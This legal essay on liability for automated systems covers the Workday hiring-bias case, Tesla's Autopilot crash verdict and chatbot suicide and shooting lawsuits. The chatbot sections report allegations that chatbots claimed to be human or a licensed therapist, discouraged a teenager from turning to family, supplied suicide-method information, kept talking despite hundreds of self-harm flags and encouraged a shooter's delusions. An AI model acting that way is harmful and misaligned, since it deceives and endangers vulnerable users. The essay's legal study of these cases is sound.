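The legal agent in this theory is Workday, Inc., not its software. Some of the language around the case obscures this. Lin referred to delegating functions to "an automated agent", and Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* (*Stanford Law Review Online*, 2026), which defends Lin's reasoning, ends by saying that the algorithm "was always the agent". But Chang's argument is about vendors. An employer hands its screening to Workday, which does the work with software much as a recruitment firm might do it with clerks. The theory is therefore compatible with the status claim.

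Agency law normally requires that the principal control the agent, but employers cannot inspect Workday's algorithms. Chang argues that a right of control is enough, even if the principal rarely uses it. An employer can switch off a feature, override a result or end the contract. Workday argued that it was only a toolmaker because customers can disable or ignore its features, but their ability to do so is also evidence that they had the control over Workday that agency law requires.

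Lin was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she assumed that the facts in the complaint were true and asked whether they would plausibly amount to a violation. She did not decide whether Workday had discriminated against anyone. She allowed the disparate-impact claims on race, age and disability to continue but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley had argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but that knowledge does not establish intent.

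### From one applicant to 15,000

On 16 May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective action on the age claim, which lets people with similar claims choose to join. Four more applicants over forty had already joined. The collective covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". They qualify only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them unfavourably, and either the employer received that result or the software rejected them automatically.

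Workday objected that nobody could belong to this group because Workday did not make recommendations. Lin pointed out that its website advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations", and said that a "low" grade from Candidate Skills Match could count as denying an applicant a recommendation. Workday also said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform during the period, and that a notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that this estimate ignored the limits on the collective, and that "allegedly widespread discrimination" was no reason to withhold notice.

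The four applicants had admitted under questioning that they sometimes applied for jobs they were not qualified for, and one had got a job at Target through the platform. Lin thought these facts might affect their damages, but not their right to ask for an end to the practice. They alleged that they had to compete on unequal terms, an injury an applicant can suffer whether or not she would have got the job.

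The applicants had to clear only a "low bar" at this stage, according to *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (Bloomberg Government, 2025). The approval meant only that others would be told about the case. In July 2025 Lin extended the collective to cover two features, Spotlight and Fetch, from HiredScore, which Workday had bought the year before. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

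### The rulings of 2026

Workday next argued that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. HR Dive reported that two federal appeals courts agree. A 2017 California decision went the other way, but Workday said it had relied on deference to the EEOC, a practice the Supreme Court ended in *Loper Bright* (2024). Lin rejected the argument on 6 March 2026 because the 2017 decision had not depended on deference. She dismissed claims under California's employment discrimination law and the federal disability law, according to MLex's *Workday partly loses bid to dismiss US discrimination claims* (2026), but let the applicants plead them again. Heather Bussing, an employment lawyer, summed up the ruling in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* as "not much, carry on". Law360 reported that Lin refused in July to let Workday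 appeal immediately.

The EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley in 2024 (Seyfarth Shaw, *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*, 2026), but federal policy then shifted. The EEOC withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025, and an executive order that April directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Chang argues convincingly that this shift does little to weaken the theory that Workday is an agent, because the statute itself uses the word "agent" and courts can define it using the common law without the EEOC.

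In May, a magistrate judge denied the applicants' request for the data from Workday's own bias tests. The judge held that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

On 22 June Lin let the revised California claims proceed. The applicants now alleged that Workday designed and ran its screening tools from its California headquarters. Workday argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable. Lin disagreed because under California law an agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities, as Maatman and colleagues explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The applicants therefore may not have to prove that each of hundreds of employers is liable before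 they can hold Workday liable. California regulations from October 2025 also define an agent to include anyone who performs an employer's traditional functions through an automated decision system.

In September the applicants asked to represent classes of people who would be included without opting in, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked Lin to break up the age collective. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It said there was no evidence that its AI had scored most of the 15,000, and that the applicants' expert had not analysed age or given an opinion on causation.

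Workday also said that applicants described the same rejections and lack of response from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If that is accurate, the applicants' experiences cannot show whether the AI made a difference. That would require comparing how older and younger applicants fared with the features on and off. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

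### Vendors that never see the decision

The industry's main objection is that the employer is in charge. Constellation Research, a technology analyst firm, urged other vendors to file a brief supporting Workday on this ground. The objection is most persuasive when it concerns what a vendor can know about how its product is used. Imagine two employers that switch on the same grading feature. One reads every application and pays little attention to the grades, while the other interviews only people graded "strong". Chang would treat the vendor as an agent where recruiters rubber-stamp its recommendations, but not where they use them as one input among several. Under that test, Workday is the second employer's agent but not the first's, although it sold both the same product and may not know how each uses the grades. Workday made a similar point in its November filings, arguing that a court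 could judge agency only job by job.

But a vendor can test whether its grades disadvantage older people before it sells the feature, without seeing any hiring decisions. The dispute over privilege shows that Workday does test for bias. An employer with thirty applicants for a job could hardly detect a small bias, and could not correct the model if it did. The economic argument for use-based rules therefore implies that the vendor should be responsible for biased grades and the employer for how much weight it gives them.

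Chang adds that staffing agencies have faced this kind of liability for decades without collapsing, and that vendors and employers can divide the cost by contract. The comparison with staffing agencies is imperfect because an agency usually knows whom it has turned away. The point about contracts is stronger, since Workday could charge more for its AI features or require customers to cover its losses if they ignore its advice to keep people involved in decisions.

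The limits of agency also protect some developers. Someone who publishes an open model that an employer downloads and runs has not accepted a task from that employer, so Chang would not treat the publisher as an agent. In January 2026, applicants sued another hiring software company, Eightfold AI, whose software recommends candidates to human recruiters. They avoided the question of agency by relying on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law that gives people rights over reports that companies compile about them.

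## Tesla's Autopilot and the driver who is always responsible

Workday says that employers can ignore its software's grades. Tesla similarly argues that drivers can take over from Autopilot at any moment. But a driver may have only a second or two to correct a car, far less than the week an employer can take to reconsider a grade. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put most of the blame for a fatal Autopilot crash on the driver, but found Tesla about one-third responsible and returned a verdict of about $243 million against the company.

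### Driver assistance and automated driving

The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) classifies driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road and correct the system's mistakes. At Level 3, the system drives by itself in certain conditions, and the person may look away until the system signals her to take over. At Level 4, nobody has to take over as long as the car stays within the conditions its maker designed it for.

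Levels 2 and 3 differ in the person's duties as much as in the car's abilities. Two cars might follow a motorway equally well, yet one would be Level 2 because its maker requires the driver to supervise. A company that keeps its system at Level 2 therefore keeps the driver responsible, however well the car drives.

Autopilot on the 2019 Model S was a Level 2 system. It combined cruise control that adjusts to the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. In the owner's manual, Tesla warned drivers to hold the wheel, to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, and "to be in control of Model S at all times". In a motion after the Miami trial, Tesla (2025) wrote that it had designed Autopilot so that drivers would "take ultimate responsibility for their driving". Tesla's position combines the control claim with the user-responsibility claim.

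### What Tesla told the public

Tesla's publicity gave a different impression. The fullest public account of the evidence is the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom decided which claims a jury should hear. It describes a commercial in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" and that the car was driving itself. Tesla had staged parts of the commercial, and one car crashed during filming. In 2016 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. Two days before the Florida crash, he predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe, and compared the driver to an elevator operator with a lever.

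The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later concluded that the name "Autopilot" was misleading because it suggests that the driver is not in control. Other carmakers generally used words like "assist". In a survey Tesla had commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7 percent) thought the car could drive itself, a small minority but still a lot of people to make a mistake that can kill a bystander.

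The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, came closer to isolating the effect of the name in a 2019 survey. It asked about 2,000 drivers what they could safely do with several driver-assistance systems, identified only by name. Forty-eight percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", compared with no more than a third for any other system. Some of the drivers had probably heard about Autopilot in the news, so their answers reflected the product's reputation as well as its name.

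Tesla buyers have also sued over the company's promises about "self-driving" cars. Tesla has asked a federal appeals court to break up their class action, arguing that no evidence shows that every member saw the statement at issue, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S home from Boca Raton to Key Largo. He had turned on Autopilot, which limited the car to 45 miles an hour on that road, but he pressed the accelerator to go 62. "I dropped my phone, and looked down," he told police, as quoted in Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025). The car ran a stop sign where the road ended and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides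 Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither warned McGee about them nor braked. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before the collision. At 62 miles an hour, a car covers about 150 feet in that time, too short a distance to stop in. But McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away if he had been watching, which would have given him about 11 seconds to react.

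He also testified that he knew it was his job to drive safely and stop at signs. Yet he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to avoid a parked car. Bloom wrote that a juror might compare the driver to a ship's captain, who is responsible for the voyage but assumes the first mate can step in. Her comparison explains how a driver can accept full responsibility and still misjudge how closely he needs to watch.

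### Who caused it

Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash because he was speeding, looking for his phone and pressing the accelerator. It said that no car would have stopped "when the driver was telling it to 'go'", and that no car on sale anywhere in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It also warned that a verdict against it would discourage safety features, because almost any such feature might embolden a few reckless drivers.

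Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes blaming the driver as Tesla's established strategy, which had already won it a trial. This argument is most convincing when the driver has taken over completely. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, federal investigators found that a driver whose Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman had fully pressed the accelerator, which "overrode" Autopilot. McGee, by contrast, never pressed the pedal more than a fifth of the way, and Autopilot kept steering.

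The victims' lawyers accepted that McGee had been careless but argued that Tesla's design had encouraged it. Their experts were Alan Moore, who reconstructs crashes, and Mary Cummings, who studies the safety of autonomous systems. They criticised three parts of the design.

Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not meant for, including Card Sound Road, a rural two-lane road where people often walked and parked. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had recommended that carmakers limit such systems to suitable conditions. Cadillac already did this by geofencing, which uses maps to restrict where a system will operate. Tesla replied that only Cadillac's model, out of more than 70 with driver assistance, had such a limit, and that Cadillac needed it because its system let drivers take their hands off the wheel.

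The experts also thought Tesla monitored the wrong thing. Its system checked for hands on the steering wheel, and McGee's were there for the last 20 seconds. Tesla cited this as evidence that he was in control, but Cummings thought it showed the defect, because a camera pointed at his face would have detected that he wasn't looking at the road.

The third criticism was that the car failed to act on what it had detected. Tesla answered that the detection happened in "shadow mode", which collected data for future features and was not connected to the brakes. Emergency braking in 2019 was for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and Tesla said extending it to objects outside the lane would have made cars brake for things that weren't there.

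The record of McGee's earlier driving was more damaging to Tesla than any of these design comparisons. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts", which locked him out of Autopilot for inattention. He often got around the lockout by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again. On the drive that ended in the crash, he had already received one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla's system had recorded this misuse, so the company could have closed the loophole for every driver with a longer suspension.

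The evidence that a better design would have prevented this crash was weaker. Both experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even in a car without Autopilot. Bloom still sent the case to trial because Florida law requires a defect to be a substantial cause of an injury, not the only one. She dismissed a claim of negligent misrepresentation because the victims themselves had not relied on anything Tesla said.

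She also let the jury consider whether Tesla had warned drivers adequately. McGee had never read the manual, which would normally defeat such a claim, but the victims argued that it was hard to find on the car's touchscreen. Bloom regarded the messages that appeared when he switched on Autosteer as instructions rather than warnings, because they told him to pay attention without mentioning injury or death.

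### How the jury reached $243 million

Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. The jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and it added punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation for Angulo | $70,000,000 |
| Compensation for Benavides Leon's parents | $59,000,000 |
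| Total compensation | $129,000,000 |
| Tesla's 33 percent share | $42,570,000 |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200,000,000 |
| Total against Tesla | $242,570,000 |

CarComplaints' *Benavides v. Tesla* gives the same total to the dollar. The $329 million in early reports is the full compensation plus the punitive damages, before any reduction for McGee's fault. One heading in Tesla's motion puts the company's share of the compensation at $42.3 million, which is slightly too low for 33 percent.

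Under Florida's version of comparative fault, Tesla does not have to pay McGee's $86.43 million share. McGee had settled with the victims earlier, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Upholds $243M Verdict against Tesla in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case* (2026). The European Union's new product liability directive would make Tesla liable to the victims for McGee's share as well. But the directive does not provide for punitive damages, which make up 82 percent of the Florida award.

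Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. She refused in a decision made public on 20 February 2026, saying that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups filed a brief urging the court not to create a duty to install features that are not yet standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

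The punitive award is the most vulnerable part of the verdict. Florida requires "a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter", and a state appeals court decided in February 2025 that Tesla's conduct in another Autopilot crash did not meet that standard. Bloom distinguished that case because its record contained no comparable evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) contrasts the $200 million award with the jury's finding that McGee was mainly at fault. This objection is weak because a driver can cause most of a crash while the manufacturer's recklessness causes the rest.

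Tesla also says that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times the compensation it owes. That would reduce them to $127.71 million and the total to $170.28 million. The limit would make no difference if it were based on the full $129 million in compensation, since three times that is $387 million. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reported that Tesla also relies on a pre-trial agreement that it says caps the award.

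### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control. She names this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision, though a moral crumple zone protects the technological system instead of the driver. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, lost control of the aircraft. Public discussion focused on their errors and paid less attention to how automation had eroded their skills.

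McGee fits this description poorly. He chose to speed and to reach for his phone, he had a long view of the intersection, and the jury held Tesla liable too. A better test is the death of Elaine Herzberg. An Uber test vehicle killed her on 18 March 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit behind the wheel and intervene if necessary.

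The NTSB found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed it discarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. When the system detected an emergency, with 1.2 seconds left, it did not brake for another second, because Uber had added a delay to prevent false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking for when the car was driving itself, and had reduced the crew from two people to one.

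Vasquez had been looking down at a phone for much of the journey. Police concluded that she was streaming a television show, though her lawyers said she was only listening to it. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency.

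Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. In March 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Another prosecutor charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Elish's idea therefore explains the criminal outcome better than the civil one. Only Vasquez was convicted, although Uber's decisions had left a single, poorly supervised person as the last protection against a known weakness. She deserved some of the blame because she could have acted, but the criminal law had no equivalent way to blame Uber for its part.

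### How well people supervise machines

Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are bad at watching for rare events. Norman Mackworth, who was investigating why wartime radar operators missed signals, asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a clock face for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more after the first half-hour. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge added that automation leaves people with the hardest cases while taking away the practice they need to handle them.

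Studies on real roads give mixed results. In a small study in 2021, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety lent people cars for a month. Those using Volvo's lane-centring system were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, at the end of the month as at the beginning. Lex Fridman and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded Tesla owners over about 323,000 miles, roughly a third of them driven on Autopilot, and reported in 2019 that the drivers generally stayed alert enough to handle difficult situations.

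The results are compatible, because a driver can become less attentive and still cope almost every time. Americans drive tens of millions of miles for each death on the road, so even a long study will probably include no fatal crash. Drivers' success with ordinary difficulties in such a study is weak evidence of how they would handle the rare one that arises while they are looking at the floor.

### Who has the better incentive

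A rule that the driver is always responsible gives drivers a reason to pay attention, but the risk of dying in a crash already gives them a stronger one. The threat of a lawsuit can deter a driver from picking up a phone, but it cannot do much to stop attention from fading after an uneventful hour. The manufacturer decides how the car detects inattention, where the system will work and how long a careless driver loses access to it. If the manufacturer never has to pay damages when drivers predictably fail to supervise the system, it can sell more convenient automation and leave others to bear the losses.

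If the manufacturer had to pay for everything, some drivers would take less care. Dividing the loss, as the Miami jury did, gives both the driver and the manufacturer a reason to take care, but the manufacturer's can be too weak. Suppose better monitoring would cost Tesla $60 million across its cars and prevent one crash like McGee's. It would be worth buying, since the jury valued the harm from that crash at $129 million. But a company that expected to pay only 33 percent of that would save $42.57 million by preventing the crash, and might reasonably decide against the monitoring.

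Punitive damages can fill that gap. By this measure, $200 million is far more than one crash requires, though it is easier to justify if most victims recover nothing. Tesla's warning about discouraging safety features has some merit, because a company that expects enormous awards may withdraw a feature that prevents more crashes than it causes. But the victims only needed to show that Tesla should have restricted and supervised the use of Autopilot, not that it should have withheld the feature.

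### When the car is the driver

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car qualifies as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, takes responsibility for how the car drives. The person in the driver's seat becomes the "user-in-charge", and prosecutors cannot charge her with offences such as careless driving or running a red light if they happen while the car is driving itself. The regulator can instead fine the company, or suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation.

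She keeps duties that don't depend on who is driving, such as insuring the car and making sure children wear seat belts. Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, an injured person claims from the car's insurer and does not have to wait for the companies to settle any dispute about the software. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

The Act would not have moved McGee's responsibility to Tesla, because his car required constant supervision and could not have qualified. Vasquez would also have remained a driver, since her job was to monitor the car. The Act does make it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. A British carmaker that wanted to advertise a car as needing no real driver would have to accept responsibility for the driving.

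The handover will be the hardest moment under the Act. A car may ask the user-in-charge to take control, and she loses her immunity if she has not done so by the end of a transition period. She must therefore stay fit to drive, even though she doesn't have to watch the road. To limit the risk of another moral crumple zone, the Act requires the car to give her enough time to take over, and to deal safely with the situation if she fails to respond. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

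## Chatbot lawsuits and Grok's images: blaming the user of a general-purpose tool

Tesla could tell drivers which roads Autopilot was for, but the maker of a general-purpose chatbot can't give users a comparable list, because people use the same product for homework, recipes, companionship and, in a few cases, preparing for a suicide or a shooting. Bereaved families, survivors and state governments have sued over some of these cases. Character Technologies and OpenAI have raised several defences, some of which are much more consistent than others with the claim that a chatbot is a tool.

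### The defences open to a chatbot maker

| Defence | What the company argues | How it relates to the tool claim |
|---|---|---|
| The output is speech | The First Amendment, the US guarantee of free speech, protects it | Poor fit, because it compares the chatbot to a book or a game |
| The chatbot is a service | Product liability does not apply, so victims must prove carelessness | Poor fit, because most tools are products |
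| The user misused it | The user broke the terms of use or got round the safeguards | A direct form of the user-responsibility claim |
| The information was public | The user could have found the same facts elsewhere | Treats the chatbot as a reference work |
| The harm was unforeseeable | The company could not have known what this user would do | Supports the user-responsibility claim |

Calling a chatbot a tool weakens the argument that it is a service. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had fallen gravely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, by calling the charts "highly technical tools", more like a compass than a book about how to use one. It thus treated being a tool as a reason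 for product liability to apply.

The speech defence has a similar problem. If a chatbot were only an instrument of the person typing, its output would be that person's own expression. The companies instead compare the output to books and video games, which somebody other than the reader or player created. Lawyers may plead inconsistent defences, so the conflict does not defeat any of them, but it makes "tool" a poor summary of what the companies argue in court.

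Misuse is the defence closest to the claim that the user is responsible, but in most US states it defeats a product liability claim only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen the misuse. A chair maker, for example, has to allow for people standing on chairs. A California law, AB 316, also rules out the defence that the AI acted autonomously.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to artificial characters, along with its two founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida took Garcia's allegations as true when ruling on the defendants' motions to dismiss. Garcia alleged that her son had become addicted to the app within a couple of months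 and believed he had fallen in love with a character based on *Game of Thrones*. She also alleged that many characters insisted they were real people, and that one he talked to claimed to be a licensed therapist.

The companies mainly argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. Conway accepted part of this argument, allowing Character Technologies to assert its users' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer vendor assert the rights of young men who wanted to buy beer. She made the status claim in a footnote, noting that the chatbot itself has no constitutional rights because it is not a person.

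The company then had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and it relied mostly on analogies to characters in video games and conversations on social media. Conway replied that the question was how the output resembled protected media, not whether it did. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through dialogue, plot and music. Conway also cited a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who wondered whether a company makes an expressive choice when it hands decisions about content to a large language model. Conway concluded that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that point in the case.

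She therefore left the question open, which some of her critics understate. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), an article from the conservative think tank AEI, called a possible answer of "no" unfortunate, and *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis "cursory". The critics have a reasonable point about readers. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a tax rule receives information much as they would from a book, and their interest in reading it does not obviously depend on whether a person wrote it. Lawyers for the developers also warned of a "chilling effect" on the industry, according to an Associated Press report republished by Middle Tennessee State University. But winning this argument would not end every lawsuit, because a company could still be sued for lacking an age check even if its chatbot's words are speech.

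Conway used a similar distinction to decide whether the app was a product. Florida courts do not treat ideas or words as products, but one had held that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product when a passer-by claimed that its design had distracted a driver. Garcia complained about the content of her son's conversations, including remarks about suicide. She also complained that the app did not confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, had no way to report problems, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product "so far as" the claims came from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it.

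This line is clear for an age check, which a company can add without deciding what anyone may read, but less clear for a character's mannerisms. Garcia alleged that the characters stuttered and typed "Uhm" to seem human, and those mannerisms are both words and design choices. One way to draw the line is to ask whether the company could fix the problem without suppressing a particular idea. For example, a character could stop claiming to be human and still discuss love, death or *Game of Thrones*.

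Conway also rejected the argument that Character Technologies owed Sewell no duty of care. She found no authority for Garcia's theory that control over the app created the kind of duty a hospital owes to a patient in its custody. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk that they can control. Garcia alleged that the founders had wanted to release an earlier chatbot while working at Google, but Google had refused, citing its safety policies. Google employees had also warned that people might read too much meaning into a model's text. On those allegations, the companies could foresee the type of harm, even if nobody could predict a particular conversation.

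The order let most of the case proceed, including the claims against Google, and dismissed only a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. It has limited authority because Conway, a trial judge, was deciding only what Garcia could try to prove. The parties settled in January 2026, before any jury decided whether the app was defective or any appeals court reviewed Conway's treatment of speech or products.

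### Raine v. OpenAI and the misuse defence

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, includes claims of defective design and failure to warn under both strict product liability and negligence.

The Raines allege that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it. They say it discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about suicide methods. They blame several design choices, including a memory that stored personal details, humanlike expressions of sympathy and replies that encouraged him to keep talking. According to the complaint, OpenAI's own monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nothing ended the conversations. The Raines also say that ChatGPT was designed to refuse requests for copyrighted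 text. If so, this helps them show that a reasonable alternative design existed, because OpenAI already knew how to make ChatGPT refuse requests.

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI attributed the harm partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as quoted in LexisNexis' *OpenAI defends ChatGPT in lawsuit over U.S. teen's death*. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm. The company also denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT the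 way OpenAI had programmed it to work.

"Unforeseeable" is the weakest word in OpenAI's list, because a company that prohibits self-harm in its terms, scans messages for it and trains a model to recommend crisis lines has foreseen that some users will be suicidal. The 100 referrals are better evidence that OpenAI took care, but they also raise the question of why the conversation continued after so many of them. OpenAI's argument about causation is stronger. A jury could believe that Adam was in serious danger before he opened ChatGPT. It would then have to decide whether the product made his death more likely, which is much harder to establish than whether a car hit a parked vehicle.

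The case is now part of a much larger proceeding. On 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 lawsuits over suicides and other harms be coordinated, as the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported. The order is headed *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026), but the heading doesn't settle whether ChatGPT is a product, and OpenAI argues that it is a service. By December there were 33 lawsuits, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Whether ChatGPT is a product was still a central issue. The EU has settled that question for software by statute, but US judges are deciding it case by case.

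One of the newer cases shows how difficult it can be to draw Conway's line between design and ideas. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in Lebanon in April 2026, told KQED in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* that "eudaimonia" (the Greek idea of a flourishing life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. His lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor, introduced dark existential ideas unprompted and romanticised the deaths of ancient Stoics. A bookshop can sell the Stoics to a teenager without fear of a lawsuit, so the family has a better argument in the allegations about things a book cannot do. They allege that Mathias asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself, that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone, and that it later helped him schedule posts to appear after his death.

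### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman at Florida State University in Tallahassee killed Tiru Chabba and Robert Morales and wounded several others. Unlike Adam Raine and Mathias Habib, who were users themselves, Chabba and Morales had no connection with the gunman's chatbot account. Phoenix Ikner, a student at the university, faces two charges of first-degree murder. In May 2026 Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued Ikner and OpenAI in federal court.

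FOX 35 Orlando's *ChatGPT lawsuit* (2026) reports the allegation that Ikner had more than 16,000 interactions with ChatGPT over about 18 months. Joshi's lawyers allege in the complaint, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), that ChatGPT identified guns from photographs Ikner uploaded and explained how to use them, including shortly before the attack. They say the conversations taken together "would have led any thinking human" to conclude that he was planning to harm people, and that ChatGPT either failed to connect the warning signs or was never properly designed to recognise them. Gold's *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit* (2026) reports the family's allegation that ChatGPT "inflamed and encouraged" Ikner's delusions. The family also described Ikner and ChatGPT as "co-conspiring", according to Waagmeester's *Alleged FSU shooter was 'co-conspiring' with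 ChatGPT, new lawsuit alleges* (2026).

OpenAI denied wrongdoing. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that ChatGPT had given "factual responses to questions" using information widely available from public sources, and had not encouraged illegal activity, as Martin (2026) reported in *The widow of a man killed in a Florida mass shooting*. He also called ChatGPT a general-purpose tool that people use for legitimate purposes, according to Observer Local News' *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT assisted in FSU shooting*. Joshi's lawyers describe ChatGPT as a product that reasons and communicates actively with its users, rather than "a passive repository for information", partly because Section 230 covers only information that other people provide.

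Whether the public-information defence succeeds depends less on each answer than on what Ikner had already typed, and on whether a reasonably designed system would have treated his questions as connected. A gun shop clerk can lawfully explain how to load a shotgun, and the explanation is in the manual. But if the customer has just described a plan to shoot students, a clerk who gives the same explanation is helping with the crime.

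Joshi also has to prove that ChatGPT's answers contributed to her husband's death. According to her complaint, the shotgun failed to fire and the gunman went back for a handgun. The alleged last-minute instructions about the shotgun may therefore matter less to causation than the earlier conversations about the handgun, the timing and the location. OpenAI might also argue that a man with access to both weapons could have carried out the attack without a chatbot.

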